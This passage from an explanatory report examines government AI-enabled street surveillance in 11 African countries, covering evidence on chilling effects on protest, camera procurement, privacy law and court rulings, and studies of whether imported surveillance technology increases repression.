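Murray and colleagues interviewed 44 people, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. They chose people who had experienced direct government surveillance or strongly suspected it. The interviewees included opposition members, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists.

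The researchers found three main effects, which were similar in both countries:

- **Self-censorship.** A Ugandan who appeared on television said that the owners of media houses had persuaded him to tone down his criticism, and that "now I have to talk in parables". A Zimbabwean artist had turned down well-paid work for fear of a clash with the authorities.
- **Avoiding people under surveillance.** One Ugandan said that even embassies kept contact to a minimum, because they thought that dealing with people under surveillance put them at risk.
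- **Loss of trust.** A Zimbabwean activist had stopped organising large demonstrations and held small ones with trusted friends, because any newcomer might be an informer.

The interviews are good evidence that surveillance has disrupted political organising. They also show that people often adapt instead of giving up, so a count of protests could miss much of the damage. One well-known Zimbabwean said that about a third of their tweets contained information from people who were afraid to post it themselves.

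These accounts are poor evidence about cameras, though, because they mostly describe informers, infiltrated WhatsApp groups and police questions about social media posts. One activist discovered that her boyfriend was a state agent, and agents had bribed another activist's gardener. Stevens and colleagues explain that labour is so cheap in Zimbabwe that informers often cost less than technical surveillance. A separate report by Unwanted Witness, with case studies from seven African countries, emphasises spyware and other digital surveillance.

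Murray and colleagues didn't try to isolate the effect of any one method, which they consider "untenable" because governments use several together. Their approach is a reasonable way to study what activists go through, but it means the interviews can't show what would change if a government switched off its cameras.

The interviews also can't show how common the effects are among the public, because people who had noticed no surveillance weren't eligible. The researchers may have missed the people most affected by surveillance. Several of those they approached in Zimbabwe declined or didn't reply, and some former activists may have left politics altogether.

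Stevens and colleagues describe 12 Zimbabwean interviews in more detail, including one with a state security officer. The two papers share several authors and quotations, so these are evidently the same interviews and not independent confirmation. Wakabi also co-wrote the paper by Murray and colleagues, so it isn't fully independent of the 2026 study either.

The Zimbabwean government sometimes wants people to know that it is watching. Its information minister said that a "cyber-team" constantly monitored social media, and police have shown people their own posts during questioning. In 2007 the state secretly filmed Pius Ncube, a Catholic archbishop and critic of the government, in his bedroom, and the footage appeared on prime-time television. He resigned and stopped commenting on politics. Such publicity can frighten far more people than agents watch, and a government could use street cameras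 in the same way. Ugandan police may have done so in 2020, when they announced that facial recognition was helping them find rioters.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest in Chinese prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces. They used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

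Simply comparing prefectures would be misleading, because police buy more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The places with the most facial recognition could therefore also have the most protests, even if the technology reduced protest.

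The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police can't control. They estimated how much favourable weather increased unrest, and compared prefectures where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition with those where they had bought little. As an invented example, suppose such weather raises the number of incidents from 10 to 14 where the police have little of the technology, but only from 10 to 11 where they have a lot. The actual results followed this pattern, which suggests that the technology limited unrest.

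Facial recognition bought by other government bodies had no such effect. That makes it less likely that a general difference between prefectures, such as wealth, caused the result.

This is fairly strong evidence that police facial recognition reduced unrest in China, but it doesn't show that fear was the reason. Democracy Digest quotes Beraja as calling the technology effective "in chilling unrest", but the police could also have arrested organisers before a protest or reached crowds sooner. Prefectures that had unrest also bought more high-resolution cameras, and police forces with more facial recognition hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs. The software may not have had much effect without those other changes.

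Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their result can't be applied directly to Africa, because networks such as Nigeria's and Kenya's appear to have been much less capable. It is better evidence of what a working system could do in Nairobi than of what the present one has done.

### What Zimbabweans fear, and what the government has bought

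Zimbabwe began signing agreements for facial recognition in 2018. CloudWalk agreed to help set up a national face database and to supply security systems for airports, railway stations and bus stations, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*. Hikvision agreed to provide software for border posts, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe to use Hikvision facial recognition technology for border control*. Huawei and Hikvision now supply most public surveillance equipment, and local companies do some of the integration, according to NewsDay's *Zimbabwe is installing AI traffic cameras*.

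The 2026 study puts Zimbabwe's spending at $10 million, which is probably too low. Privacy International cites reports from March 2020 that Huawei had allegedly received $20 million to start a grid of public cameras. The money was part of a five-year smart-city plan that NewsDay puts at $100 million. The researchers may have counted only a contract they could confirm, or the government may have spent less than it planned. Using $20 million would raise the 11-country total by only 0.5%.

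More cameras that can recognise faces and number plates are going up in street lights and parking zones in Harare, Bulawayo, Mutare and Victoria Falls, according to CITE's *Zim’s AI surveillance cameras spark constitutional concerns*. The government says they will improve road safety and help identify traffic offenders. It said Zim Cyber City, a separate $500 million development about 18 kilometres from central Harare, was meant to prevent crime and keep residents safe. Activists fear that the authorities could use facial recognition there to identify and suppress dissenters, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt faces criticism over biometric surveillance project for new smart city*.

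Global Voices' *Zimbabwe's cyberpunk cities fueled by China* (2023) reports that cameras are going up in cities where opposition movements are strong. As in Mozambique, this is weak evidence of political targeting, because Harare and Bulawayo, long opposition strongholds, are also the country's largest cities, where any government would start installing cameras.

Critics' fear of the cameras is reasonable in Zimbabwe, where the authorities have abducted and tortured activists. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Huawei and Cloudwalk accused of selling technology used to surveil journalists* summarises an investigation that accuses the two companies of enabling extensive monitoring of journalists there. But there is no known published case of Zimbabwean police using a street camera to find a particular journalist or protester. Wakabi's statement that Zimbabwe uses facial recognition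 to suppress dissent therefore needs more evidence than its supporters have published.

### Algeria after the Hirak

In February 2019 Algerians began weekly marches against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika's plan to run for a fifth term. He resigned that April, but the movement, known as the Hirak, kept marching to demand deeper political change. The government tried to stifle the protests, often violently (Logan and Penar 2019, *Are Africans’ freedoms slipping away?*). Organisers suspended the marches in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The marches resumed in February 2021, but the police had largely stopped them within a few months.

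The 2026 study counts 5,000 smart cameras in Algeria. It isn't clear how many were running during the Hirak protests, and according to the study's Algerian report, arrests can't be tied to the cameras with certainty. The end of the marches isn't good evidence that cameras deterred protesters either, because the pandemic, mass arrests and prosecutions are enough to explain it.

The authorities also pursued Algerian activists abroad, where the country's cameras could not see them. CIHRS (2024), a human rights organisation founded in Cairo, documents a campaign that began with the abduction of a dissident named Bouhafs and was followed by dozens of other cases. Someone in Algiers who stays quiet today may have all of this in mind as well as the cameras.

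Algeria is also expanding its network. AlgeriaTech's *The 7,400-Camera Expansion* reports that officials credit the existing cameras with better traffic flow and faster responses to incidents in central Algiers. The interior minister wants to speed up the work and extend similar systems to other large provinces. If the 7,400 cameras are all additional, they will more than double the study's total for the country.

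### Why large protests can go ahead under cameras

Cameras don't make mass protest impossible. Kenya, Senegal, Uganda and Mozambique have all had large protests since their governments bought them. *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of the study, describes the Kenyan protests of 2024 and 2025 as taking place under surveillance.

The protests could still have been larger without the cameras. If 50,000 people march and another 5,000 stay home because of the cameras, a journalist in the street sees only the 50,000.

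Large crowds also protect the people in them. Suppose the police have enough officers to trace and arrest 500 people after a protest. The average risk of arrest is 5% in a crowd of 10,000 and 0.05% in a crowd of a million. Cameras should therefore deter people more from small protests than from large ones, and most of all from being among the first to arrive. Organisers face a higher risk in a crowd of any size because the police look for them first. Better software could weaken this protection by letting the same officers trace more people.

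Fear of cameras is also hard to separate from fear of the police. Stevens and colleagues found that concern for personal safety was a main cause of the changes in behaviour they recorded. Police in several of the 11 countries have shot protesters, and a student who stays at home for that reason would probably do so even if there were no cameras. But the two fears also reinforce each other, because being identified is much more frightening if the police beat or abduct the people they identify.

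A survey experiment could estimate how much the cameras deter people beyond their existing fear of the police. Researchers would describe the same planned march to everyone and ask how likely they were to go, but tell only a random half that cameras on the route could recognise faces. Both groups would fear the police equally, so any difference between their answers would be due to the cameras. People don't always do what they say they will, but the results would still be better evidence than anything now available from the 11 countries.

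### What do Africans think about surveillance?

Afrobarometer, an African survey network, asked people in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025 how free they felt. The surveys covered eight of the report's 11 countries, but not Algeria, Egypt or Rwanda. The table shows the share who felt "somewhat" or "completely" free, calculated from figures in *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa* (Okello, Appiah and Asunka, 2026).

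| Country | Smart cameras in the 2026 study | Free to say what they think | Free to join any political organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 500 | 82% | 90% |
| Uganda | 5,000 | 80% | 82% |
| Zambia | 1,600 | 78% | 80% |
| Kenya | 2,000 | 73% | 78% |
| Zimbabwe | not given | 64% | 69% |
| Mauritius | 4,143 | 63% | 70% |
| Mozambique | 450 | 56% | 65% |
| Nigeria | 10,000 | 50% | 79% |

The number of cameras in a country has no clear relationship with how free people feel to speak. Ugandans feel freer to speak than people in most of the other countries, although their police have said publicly that they used facial recognition after protests. Eight countries are too few for a proper test, and they differ in many other ways. Some people may also be too afraid to tell an interviewer that they don't feel free.

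Across the 38 countries, 65% of people felt free to say what they thought, down 7 percentage points from a decade earlier. Camera networks spread in that period, but Okello and colleagues also describe internet shutdowns and new laws against online speech.

Many Africans accept some surveillance. In Afrobarometer results published in 2019, 43% of respondents were willing to let governments monitor private calls and messages to detect plans for violence, while 53% supported a right to communicate in private. Support for monitoring reached 75% in Mali, according to BBC's *What we've learnt about Africa, freedom and security*. Support for privacy was well above average in two of the 11 countries, at 69% in Zimbabwe and 67% in Zambia, according to BusinessTech's *One third of South Africans are willing to let government listen*.

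The question was about private communications, with mobile phones as the example, and didn't mention street cameras. People might object less to cameras because they already expect others to see them in the street. Heidi Swart told ADF Magazine that there seems to be "sort of an acceptance by the public" of cameras that can track people, but she gave no survey figures.

Cameras could deter a few thousand activists and journalists even if a majority welcomed them as protection against robbery, because most people never organise a protest or investigate a minister. Afrobarometer's Zimbabwean survey found a divide of this kind over the monitoring of private communications. Supporters of the main opposition party objected to it more than supporters of the ruling party did, and objections were especially strong among people who had little trust in the police and courts.

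## What does the law require, and what is missing?

All 11 governments are bound by a treaty that protects privacy, and ten of them have a general data protection law. Most still lack a law setting out when the police may use street cameras to identify people, and few have a regulator strong enough to check what the police do.

### Where the three-part test comes from

In 1966 the UN adopted a treaty called the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its Article 17, quoted in Media Defence's *Data Privacy and Data Protection*, bans "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence.

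In Article 17, the test of legality comes from the word "unlawful", and the tests of necessity and proportionality come from "arbitrary". The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, wrote in 1988 that even interference permitted by law must be reasonable in the circumstances. In a 1994 case against Australia, it took "reasonable" to mean necessary and proportionate to the aim. Mutuma (2025), in *Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa*, writes that the covenant expressly provides for proportionality. Article 17 doesn't contain the word, but the requirement is well established.

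Mutuma, who teaches law at the University of Nairobi, divides the test into five questions. Does the interference have a basis in national law? Does it pursue a legitimate aim? Is it suitable for achieving that aim? Could a less restrictive measure achieve the same aim? Is the harm to the person excessive compared with the benefit?

People can complain to the Human Rights Committee only if their government has accepted a separate protocol. Algeria, Mauritius, Senegal, Uganda and Zambia have done so. Someone in Zambia who lost a case about surveillance cameras in the national courts could therefore take it to the committee, but someone in Kenya or Zimbabwe could not.

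### What the African instruments add

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty, has no article on privacy. Ayalew (2021) refers to an early draft that Kéba Mbaye, a Senegalese judge, wrote in 1979. According to Mutuma, negotiators removed privacy from the early drafts in the name of African communitarian values.

*The privacy awakening* (Singh and Power, 2019) argues that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the Charter, can and should infer a right to privacy from it. *The Role of the African Charter on Human and Peoples’ Rights* (2026) agrees that the right can be inferred from other articles, but attributes poor protection mainly to weak enforcement. For street cameras, weak enforcement is the more convincing explanation, because the covenant already binds all 11 governments to respect privacy.

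The Commission has partly filled the gap with its *Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (2019). Principle 40 recognises a right to privacy. Principle 9 sets out the three-part test, but applies it to limits on expression and access to information. Principle 41 allows only targeted surveillance, based on "specific and reasonable suspicion" of a serious crime or on another legitimate aim. It also calls for a judge's prior approval, limits on time and place, later notification of the decision, and independent review.

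Principle 41 covers communications, which don't include faces filmed in the street. If it did apply to street cameras, it would rule out checking the face of every passer-by. Principle 42 fits better because it covers all personal information. It requires the authorities to use data fairly, only for the purpose they collected it for, and no more of it than they need. It also lists consent as a condition, but this can't be meant literally for police work, because detectives would then need a suspect's permission to keep their photograph. The declaration isn't a treaty, so courts can use it to interpret rights, but governments can't be sued for breaching it alone.

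The Commission's later resolutions also do not cover street cameras. According to ICNL (2025), an organisation that works on civil society law, Resolution 473, the *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021), led to a draft study on AI, which the Commission released for comment in April 2025. The draft, *Study on human and peoples’ rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), warns that governments can misuse AI for mass surveillance. Neither the *Final Communiqué of the 86th Ordinary Session* (2026) nor the *Final communiqué of the 88th ordinary session of the ACHPR* (2026) lists the study among the documents the Commission adopted.

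Resolution 573, from 2023, covers mass surveillance and unlawful targeting, but again of communications, according to *Centre for Human Rights welcomes African Commission’s resolution* by the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria. The Commission's May 2026 resolution on human rights defenders also raised concern about growing surveillance, according to Media Rights Agenda's *African Commission Condemns Growing Attacks on Human Rights Defenders Across Africa*.

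The African Union's Malabo Convention, by contrast, is a binding treaty with detailed rules on personal data. It dates from 2014 and took effect on 8 June 2023, according to CIPIT's *The African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection*, which lists Mauritius, Mozambique, Rwanda and Senegal among its parties. Digital Watch's *Zambia ratifies AU Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection* reports that Zambia has also ratified it. The African Union's list (2024) shows that Algeria had neither signed nor ratified it by July 2024.

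Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) reports that 16 of the African Union's 55 members have ratified the Malabo Convention. It attributes the slow progress to the convention's combination of data protection, cybersecurity and electronic transactions in one text. The Youth Democracy Cohort reports 20 ratifications for 2026.

The convention's data rules cover public security and criminal prosecution, unless another law makes an exception. Before a government processes data for those purposes, it must issue a law or regulation and get advice from the data protection authority. A party to the convention that runs police facial recognition without taking both steps is probably in breach. Mozambique is the clearest likely case, if its cameras work, because it has no data protection authority.

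### Applying the test to a city-wide network

A city's cameras might check 1,000,000 faces a day against a watchlist and scan 50 people who are on it. The network interferes with the privacy of everyone it scans, even if it deletes non-matching faces within a second.

1. **Legality.** A law must be public and precise enough for people to know who can be put on the watchlist, where cameras may recognise faces, how long the police keep the data and who may search it. A general police duty to prevent crime answers none of these questions. Most of the 11 countries' networks would probably fail here.
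2. **Legitimate aim.** Catching robbers or preventing a bombing qualifies easily. Protecting a president from criticism doesn't. Police can pursue both aims with the same cameras, so a court has to look at the actual watchlists and searches.
3. **Suitability.** Monitored cameras appear to reduce some street crime, but nobody has shown that facial recognition adds to the effect. A researcher would call that question open. In court it counts against the government, which has to justify the interference.
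4. **Necessity.** The government must explain why street lights, ordinary cameras or a search of footage after a crime wouldn't do. It might succeed for a few murder suspects at one railway station. It would find this much harder for every street on every day of the year.
5. **Proportionality.** The cameras scan almost 20,000 other people for each listed person who passes. The harm to each is small if the system forgets them at once, but may be excessive if it archives their movements, since the police may catch few additional criminals that way.

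A British case shows that surveillance can pass one of these steps and fail another. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police for scanning his face, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. It found that the police had left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that their data protection assessment was deficient. But the judges found the scanning itself proportionate, because the police had used it for limited periods and deleted the faces that didn't match.

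Wakabi argues that surveillance in the 11 countries fails every part of the test, a claim he repeated to CIVICUS. His case is strongest on legality, because the missing rules are documented. On proportionality, it is strong against a permanent archive of everyone's movements, but not against every use of facial recognition. A system with a short watchlist, a clear law and immediate deletion could be proportionate.

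### The laws of the 11 countries

The table gives the main laws in force by late 2026, as far as is known. Recent amendments may have changed some details.

| Country | General data protection law | Exemption for security | Regulator | Rule on public cameras, facial recognition or AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 2018, amended 2025 | Yes, for defence and national security | Attached to the presidency | 2015 presidential decree on the national camera system |
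| Egypt | 2020 | Yes, for data held by the interior ministry and other security bodies | Under the communications minister, with security agencies on its board | None known for police cameras |
| Kenya | 2019 | Yes, but some principles still apply | Separate state office; the president appoints its head with parliament's approval | None known that binds the police |
| Mauritius | 2017, replacing a 2004 law | Yes; the prime minister can certify security grounds | Independent by law, staffed by civil servants | Code of practice for the Safe City system |
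| Mozambique | None known | – | None | None known |
| Nigeria | 2023 | Yes, for policing and national security, but some duties still apply | Independent by law; the president appoints its head | None known for police cameras |
| Rwanda | 2021 | No blanket exemption known | The national cyber security agency | Internal police procedures |
| Senegal | 2008 | Partial; security processing needs a decree and the regulator's opinion | Independent by law | Regulator's rules on installing cameras |
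| Uganda | 2019 | From consent, for policing and national security | An office within the state IT authority | None known |
| Zambia | 2021 | Yes, for national security and policing | An office within a ministry | None known |
| Zimbabwe | 2021 | Partial; security laws can replace consent for sensitive data | The telecoms regulator | None known |

A country can have relevant laws even though the study finds that none of the 11 has an adequate legal framework. The table is consistent with the narrower finding in Biometric Update that almost all of them lack a dedicated law. Algeria is a partial exception because it has a presidential decree, but a decree is a poor substitute for a law that parliament has debated.

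Much of the law is missing because the cameras came first. At least eight governments ordered or planned their networks before they had a general data protection law. Nigeria signed with ZTE 13 years before its law, Kenya began its network five years before, and Uganda started installing cameras in Kampala the year before. Mozambique signed in 2014 and still has no such law. Only Senegal and Mauritius clearly had the law first.

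Governments have often paid more attention to phones than to cameras. Mutuma counts at least 13 African states with laws that let the government intercept private conversations. Zambia replaced its cyber legislation in 2025, and *Scrutinizing Zambia's New Cyber Law Regime in the Shadow of RightsCon* (Mukena, 2026) focuses mainly on the state's access to user data and its power to restrict communications under the new legislation. In Uganda, a 2010 law requires officers to get a judge's warrant before listening to a phone call. No known Ugandan law requires a warrant to search weeks of street footage for a face, although the footage could reveal just as much about a person's life.

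### How a security exemption can remove police cameras

Section 51 of Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, for example, exempts data processing that is "necessary for national security or public interest".

Regulations that the government issued in 2021 weaken the limit that the word "necessary" seems to set. They treat the work of the country's national security organs as processing for national security. The constitution names three such organs: the army, the intelligence service and the National Police Service. On paper, an officer who reads number plates to find a stolen car is therefore doing national security work because he works for the police. Without the regulations, the police would have to explain why finding the car was a matter of national security.

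The exemption is only partial. The same section still requires everyone to process data lawfully, collect no more than they need, keep it accurate and secure it. The constitutional right to privacy also still applies, and a judge could decide that the regulations go further than the act allows. But the police can argue that they are exempt from the rules that put those principles into practice, such as a person's right to see their data and the duty to assess risks beforehand. A driver could therefore have no practical way to find out that they had been tracked excessively, even if they had a right not to be.

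Egypt's data protection law excludes personal data held by certain security bodies, including the interior ministry, which runs the police, so nobody has to show that a particular use is necessary. Nigeria's exemption is narrower, since police there must still follow the basic data protection principles and report data breaches.

### No prior assessment and little redress

None of the 11 governments assessed the human rights risks of its system before introducing it, according to CMS' summary of the study. When the oldest networks were introduced, no national data protection law required such an assessment. That is a weak excuse, because the covenant already required governments to justify interference with privacy, which they could hardly do without assessing how the cameras would affect people.

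The excuse no longer applies to new projects in Kenya. The 2019 act requires an assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and the 2021 regulations include biometric data among the examples. The 2026 plan to link street cameras to the national register fits that description. The government could avoid the duty only by relying on the security exemption.

ADF Magazine also reports from the study that all 11 countries lack adequate redress. This matters most where surveillance is secret. Unlike someone police stop because of a false match, a person whose visits to an opposition office are archived doesn't know there is anything to complain about. The Commission's declaration therefore includes notifying people later, although only about surveillance of their communications.

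Someone who does find out may still have nowhere useful to complain. In Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, the complaint would go to an office that is part of, or answers to, the government that runs the cameras. Research ICT Africa's *Governing AI-enabled surveillance in Africa* treats redress as one of seven oversight problems, alongside weak courts, parliaments, data regulators and technical audits. Even a good complaints office would achieve little if no outsider could inspect the search logs.

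### What courts have decided

No court in the 11 countries is known to have ruled on whether police may run facial recognition or license plate tracking across a city. The closest cases are about identity systems.

Mauritius introduced an identity card containing fingerprints in 2013, and a citizen named Madhewoo challenged it. In 2015 the Supreme Court let the government take the fingerprints but ruled that keeping them in a central database, with the safeguards then in place, was unconstitutional. The Privy Council in London, the country's final court of appeal, upheld the compulsory card in 2016. In 2021 the UN Human Rights Committee considered a complaint about the fingerprints that remained on the cards and found a breach of Article 17, because Mauritius hadn't shown that it had adequate protection against someone copying them from a lost or stolen card.

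The committee considered missing safeguards enough, without proof that anyone had misused a fingerprint. By the same reasoning, someone challenging a store of face templates might not have to prove that the police had used it against a critic, which is rarely possible with the available evidence. Cameras also record people's faces without their knowledge, whereas Mauritians knew they were giving their fingerprints.

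Kenya's courts have gone furthest in requiring rules and assessments before a system goes ahead. In January 2020 the High Court ruled that Huduma Namba, the national digital identity scheme, could continue only if the government first put a comprehensive regulatory framework in place. The court also struck down the collection of DNA and of the GPS coordinates of people's homes. The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority that has long had trouble getting identity documents, brought the case.

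The government went ahead with the cards that November, and the Katiba Institute went back to court. The government argued that the Data Protection Act didn't apply, because officials had collected the data before the act came into force. In October 2021 the judge rejected that argument, quashed the decision to issue the cards and ordered an assessment. If other judges follow this reasoning, predating the act won't exempt a camera network built in 2014.

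In May 2025 the High Court also ordered Worldcoin, an identity and cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes, to delete Kenyans' biometric data. The project had no adequate assessment and had offered people cryptocurrency for their consent. But Worldcoin is a private venture, and it is harder for a judge to make the police delete what they call a security database.

The known ruling on Nigeria's camera project, a 2023 order to name the companies paid under the ZTE contract, concerns openness rather than privacy. Winning such a case doesn't help much if the authorities don't keep the information, and the finance ministry's records are missing.

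The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on facial recognition of protesters, the use of AI surveillance that worries activists most. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it found that Russia had violated the rights to privacy and free expression of a man who staged a peaceful one-person protest on the Moscow metro. Police had apparently used facial recognition to identify him and to find him on the metro days later. The court's rulings don't bind African states, but judges in several of the 11 countries consult foreign human rights cases.

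### Do existing police and data laws suffice?

No government is known to have published a detailed reply to the study's legal findings. Officials usually say that the law already covers the cameras. Rwanda's police cited their internal procedures when asked about stored footage, and Kenya's interior minister pointed to the constitution's protection of peaceful assembly. Kenya's government also defended Huduma Namba in court by arguing that existing law gave enough protection.

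This argument has some merit. Parliament can't pass a new act for every new device, and a general rule against collecting excessive data applies to cameras as much as to paper files. The British judges in the Bridges case accepted that police could use facial recognition without a statute written for it. So a country can have an adequate legal framework without a facial recognition law.

But the same judges found that general police powers, a data protection act and local policies together weren't enough, because none of them settled who could be on a watchlist or where the police could look for them. That country had an independent data regulator and a surveillance camera commissioner. Police in Kampala or Harare have fewer outside checks, so the argument is weaker there. Internal procedures are weaker still, because the public can't read them and so can't rely on them, and the police can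 change them without telling anyone.

Enforcement is also a problem. *Surveillance Law in Africa* (Roberts, Mohamed Ali and colleagues, 2021) reviewed six countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal. A summary, *Surveillance laws are failing to protect privacy rights*, lists among the problems that illegitimate surveillance goes unpunished and that civil society groups are too weak to hold the state to the law. A better statute wouldn't solve either problem, and a law that merely authorised what the police already do could make matters worse.

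The answer also varies by country. Mozambique needs a basic data protection law and a regulator. Egypt would have to remove an exemption that covers its whole interior ministry. Under Senegal's existing law, the government should issue a decree for processing data for security purposes, after hearing the regulator's opinion. If it has done that for the cameras in 13 cities, it could publish the decree and the opinion. If it hasn't, the government is not following its own law.

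## Does imported surveillance technology make governments more authoritarian?

Imported surveillance technology probably helps authoritarian governments repress people, at least online. There is little evidence that it makes democracies authoritarian, and no known cross-country study has isolated the effect of street cameras.

### What the warning means

According to Biometric Update, the 2026 study warns that countries using these systems risk "collapsing into digital authoritarianism" unless they quickly put safeguards in place. Wakabi made a stronger claim when he told CIVICUS that governments already "consistently" use the systems to monitor dissent and consolidate their control. The evidence from Rwanda, Senegal and Mozambique is too thin to support "consistently", but the study's warning could still be right.

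Egypt, Algeria and Rwanda already had authoritarian governments when they installed their cameras, so the word "collapsing" doesn't suit them. The question there is whether repression got worse. The warning matters most for countries with competitive elections, such as Mauritius, Senegal, Kenya and Zambia.

Testing the warning requires looking at what governments do, since equipment alone only shows what they could do. Changes that would count as a move towards digital authoritarianism include:

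- police putting critics or peaceful protesters on watchlists, or using camera records to find and arrest them
- officials intercepting opponents' calls and messages to keep the government in power
- a government blocking websites or shutting down the internet to stop people organising
- prosecutors charging people over posts that criticise their leaders.

Digital repression means using digital technology against critics or political opponents. Buying 5,000 cameras or using them to catch a robber wouldn't qualify. Soldiers who beat opposition supporters at a roadblock are repressing them, but without digital technology. A law that permits sweeping surveillance is a warning sign, and becomes evidence once officials use it against critics. Blaming the technology also requires showing that the government's conduct got worse after the technology arrived, and by more than it would have without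 it.

People who defend the warning often conflate three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that repressive governments buy more surveillance technology, that the technology makes repression cheaper or more effective, and that it pushes democracies towards repression.

### Do repressive governments buy more surveillance technology?

Autocracies and weak democracies buy more surveillance AI from China than mature democracies do, but not more in total. The best data come from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), which uses company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 international sales of facial recognition and related AI between 2008 and 2021. Its main analysis covers the world's 100 largest economies and uses the Polity score, a standard rating of political systems, to separate mature democracies from autocracies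 and weak democracies.

| Average number of deals per buying country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The paper's summary states that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI", meaning relative to their imports of other advanced technology. After allowing for income and distance, these countries were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to buy other advanced technology from a given exporter, but only about 0.5 points less likely to buy surveillance AI. They therefore bought surveillance AI about as readily as mature democracies, not more readily.

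The finding about China is much stronger. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. A buyer's political system made almost no difference to China's sales of other advanced products. American sales of surveillance AI showed no clear bias toward either group.

Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a Chinese deal that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The estimate is only just statistically significant, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is not significant. The measure of unrest is very broad, since it counts news reports of "demands" and "disapproval" as well as protests and violence. But the researchers found no similar rise in purchases of American surveillance AI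 or of other advanced Chinese technology, and none among mature democracies, which makes coincidence less likely.

The data cover deals rather than working systems. They include prices for only about 5% of the deals, and some buyers were private businesses.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025), a study of 153 Huawei projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, reached a different result. Countries with large populations, low incomes and existing Chinese aid received more. After adjustment for such differences, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive a project. The two results are compatible because communications made up 90% of the Huawei projects by value. Many kinds of government want a cheap phone network, while facial recognition from China appeals more to undemocratic ones.

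### The problem of reverse causation

If repressive governments are more likely to buy surveillance technology, countries that have it will tend to be more repressive even if the technology has no effect. Comparing buyers with other countries therefore can't show whether the technology makes governments more repressive.

Comparing changes in repression over time helps, but it isn't enough to show that surveillance technology caused them. Suppose two governments both score 50 on a 100-point scale of repression. One president decides to stay in office beyond his term, so he orders cameras and starts arresting his rivals, and his country's score rises to 70 while the other's stays at 50. A researcher who knew only about the cameras might attribute the 20-point increase to them, even if they never worked.

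This problem affects the most alarming result in Beraja and colleagues' paper. They compared the quality of elections in 2005–2007 and around 2020 in 46 autocracies and weak democracies, and found a larger decline in those that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in imports was associated with a fall of 0.5 to 0.7 points on an index of election quality, about as large as the usual variation between these countries.

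The researchers suggest that the imports and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a move towards greater political control, and don't claim that one caused the other. Imports of Chinese weapons also rose during unrest, which fits that explanation. Buyers of American surveillance AI saw a decline of about the same size, although that estimate is less precise. If the pattern holds for American products too, special Chinese political influence is unlikely to explain it.

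Only one of the 21 countries that had bought an above-median amount of Chinese AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that had bought less. This fits the warning that imported surveillance technology makes governments more authoritarian, but if the imports made no difference, chance would produce a gap this unusual almost one time in five.

### Does the technology make repression more effective?

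The same economists' study of Chinese prefectures is good evidence that police facial recognition reduced unrest there. The best evidence for other countries comes from Carter and Carter, but it concerns the internet, not facial recognition.

The study used a method called generalized synthetic control. For each country that received a Huawei project, the method forecasts how digital repression would have developed without it, using the country's own earlier record and trends in countries that had no such project. The estimated effect is the difference between the forecast and what happened. The measures of digital repression come from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to rate each country's politics every year.

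The table shows the estimates for countries that received at least $1 million. Positive numbers mean more repression. All four estimates for autocracies are statistically significant, but none of the estimates for democracies are.

| Form of digital repression | Effect in autocracies | Effect in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking political websites | +0.40 | +0.08 |
| Shutting down the internet | +0.43 | −0.13 |
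| Monitoring social media | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Arresting people for online content | +0.21 | −0.18 |

For website blocking, the average autocracy scores 0.94 and the average democracy −1.28, a gap of 2.22 points. An effect of 0.40 is about 18% of that gap. The share is 13% if the analysis includes projects of at least $250,000, and 22% if it is limited to those of at least $10 million. Carter and Carter put the effects on blocking, shutdowns and monitoring at 20% to 25% of the gap between autocracies and democracies, and the effect on arrests at about 10%. These effects are substantial, but too small to turn a typical democracy into a typical autocracy.

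This is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison. The effects generally appeared a year or two after the agreement, which is about as long as installation might take. Other Chinese aid and weapons had no similar effect, so the experts probably weren't just assuming that a Chinese presence meant more repression. General growth in internet and telephone use had no effect either.

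The method still can't rule out that a president decided to crack down and then ordered equipment for the purpose. In that case, his country's past record wouldn't predict the crackdown, the forecast would be too low, and part of the estimated effect could be due to his decision. Even then, the equipment could matter, because a government that wants to block a website needs the means to do it.

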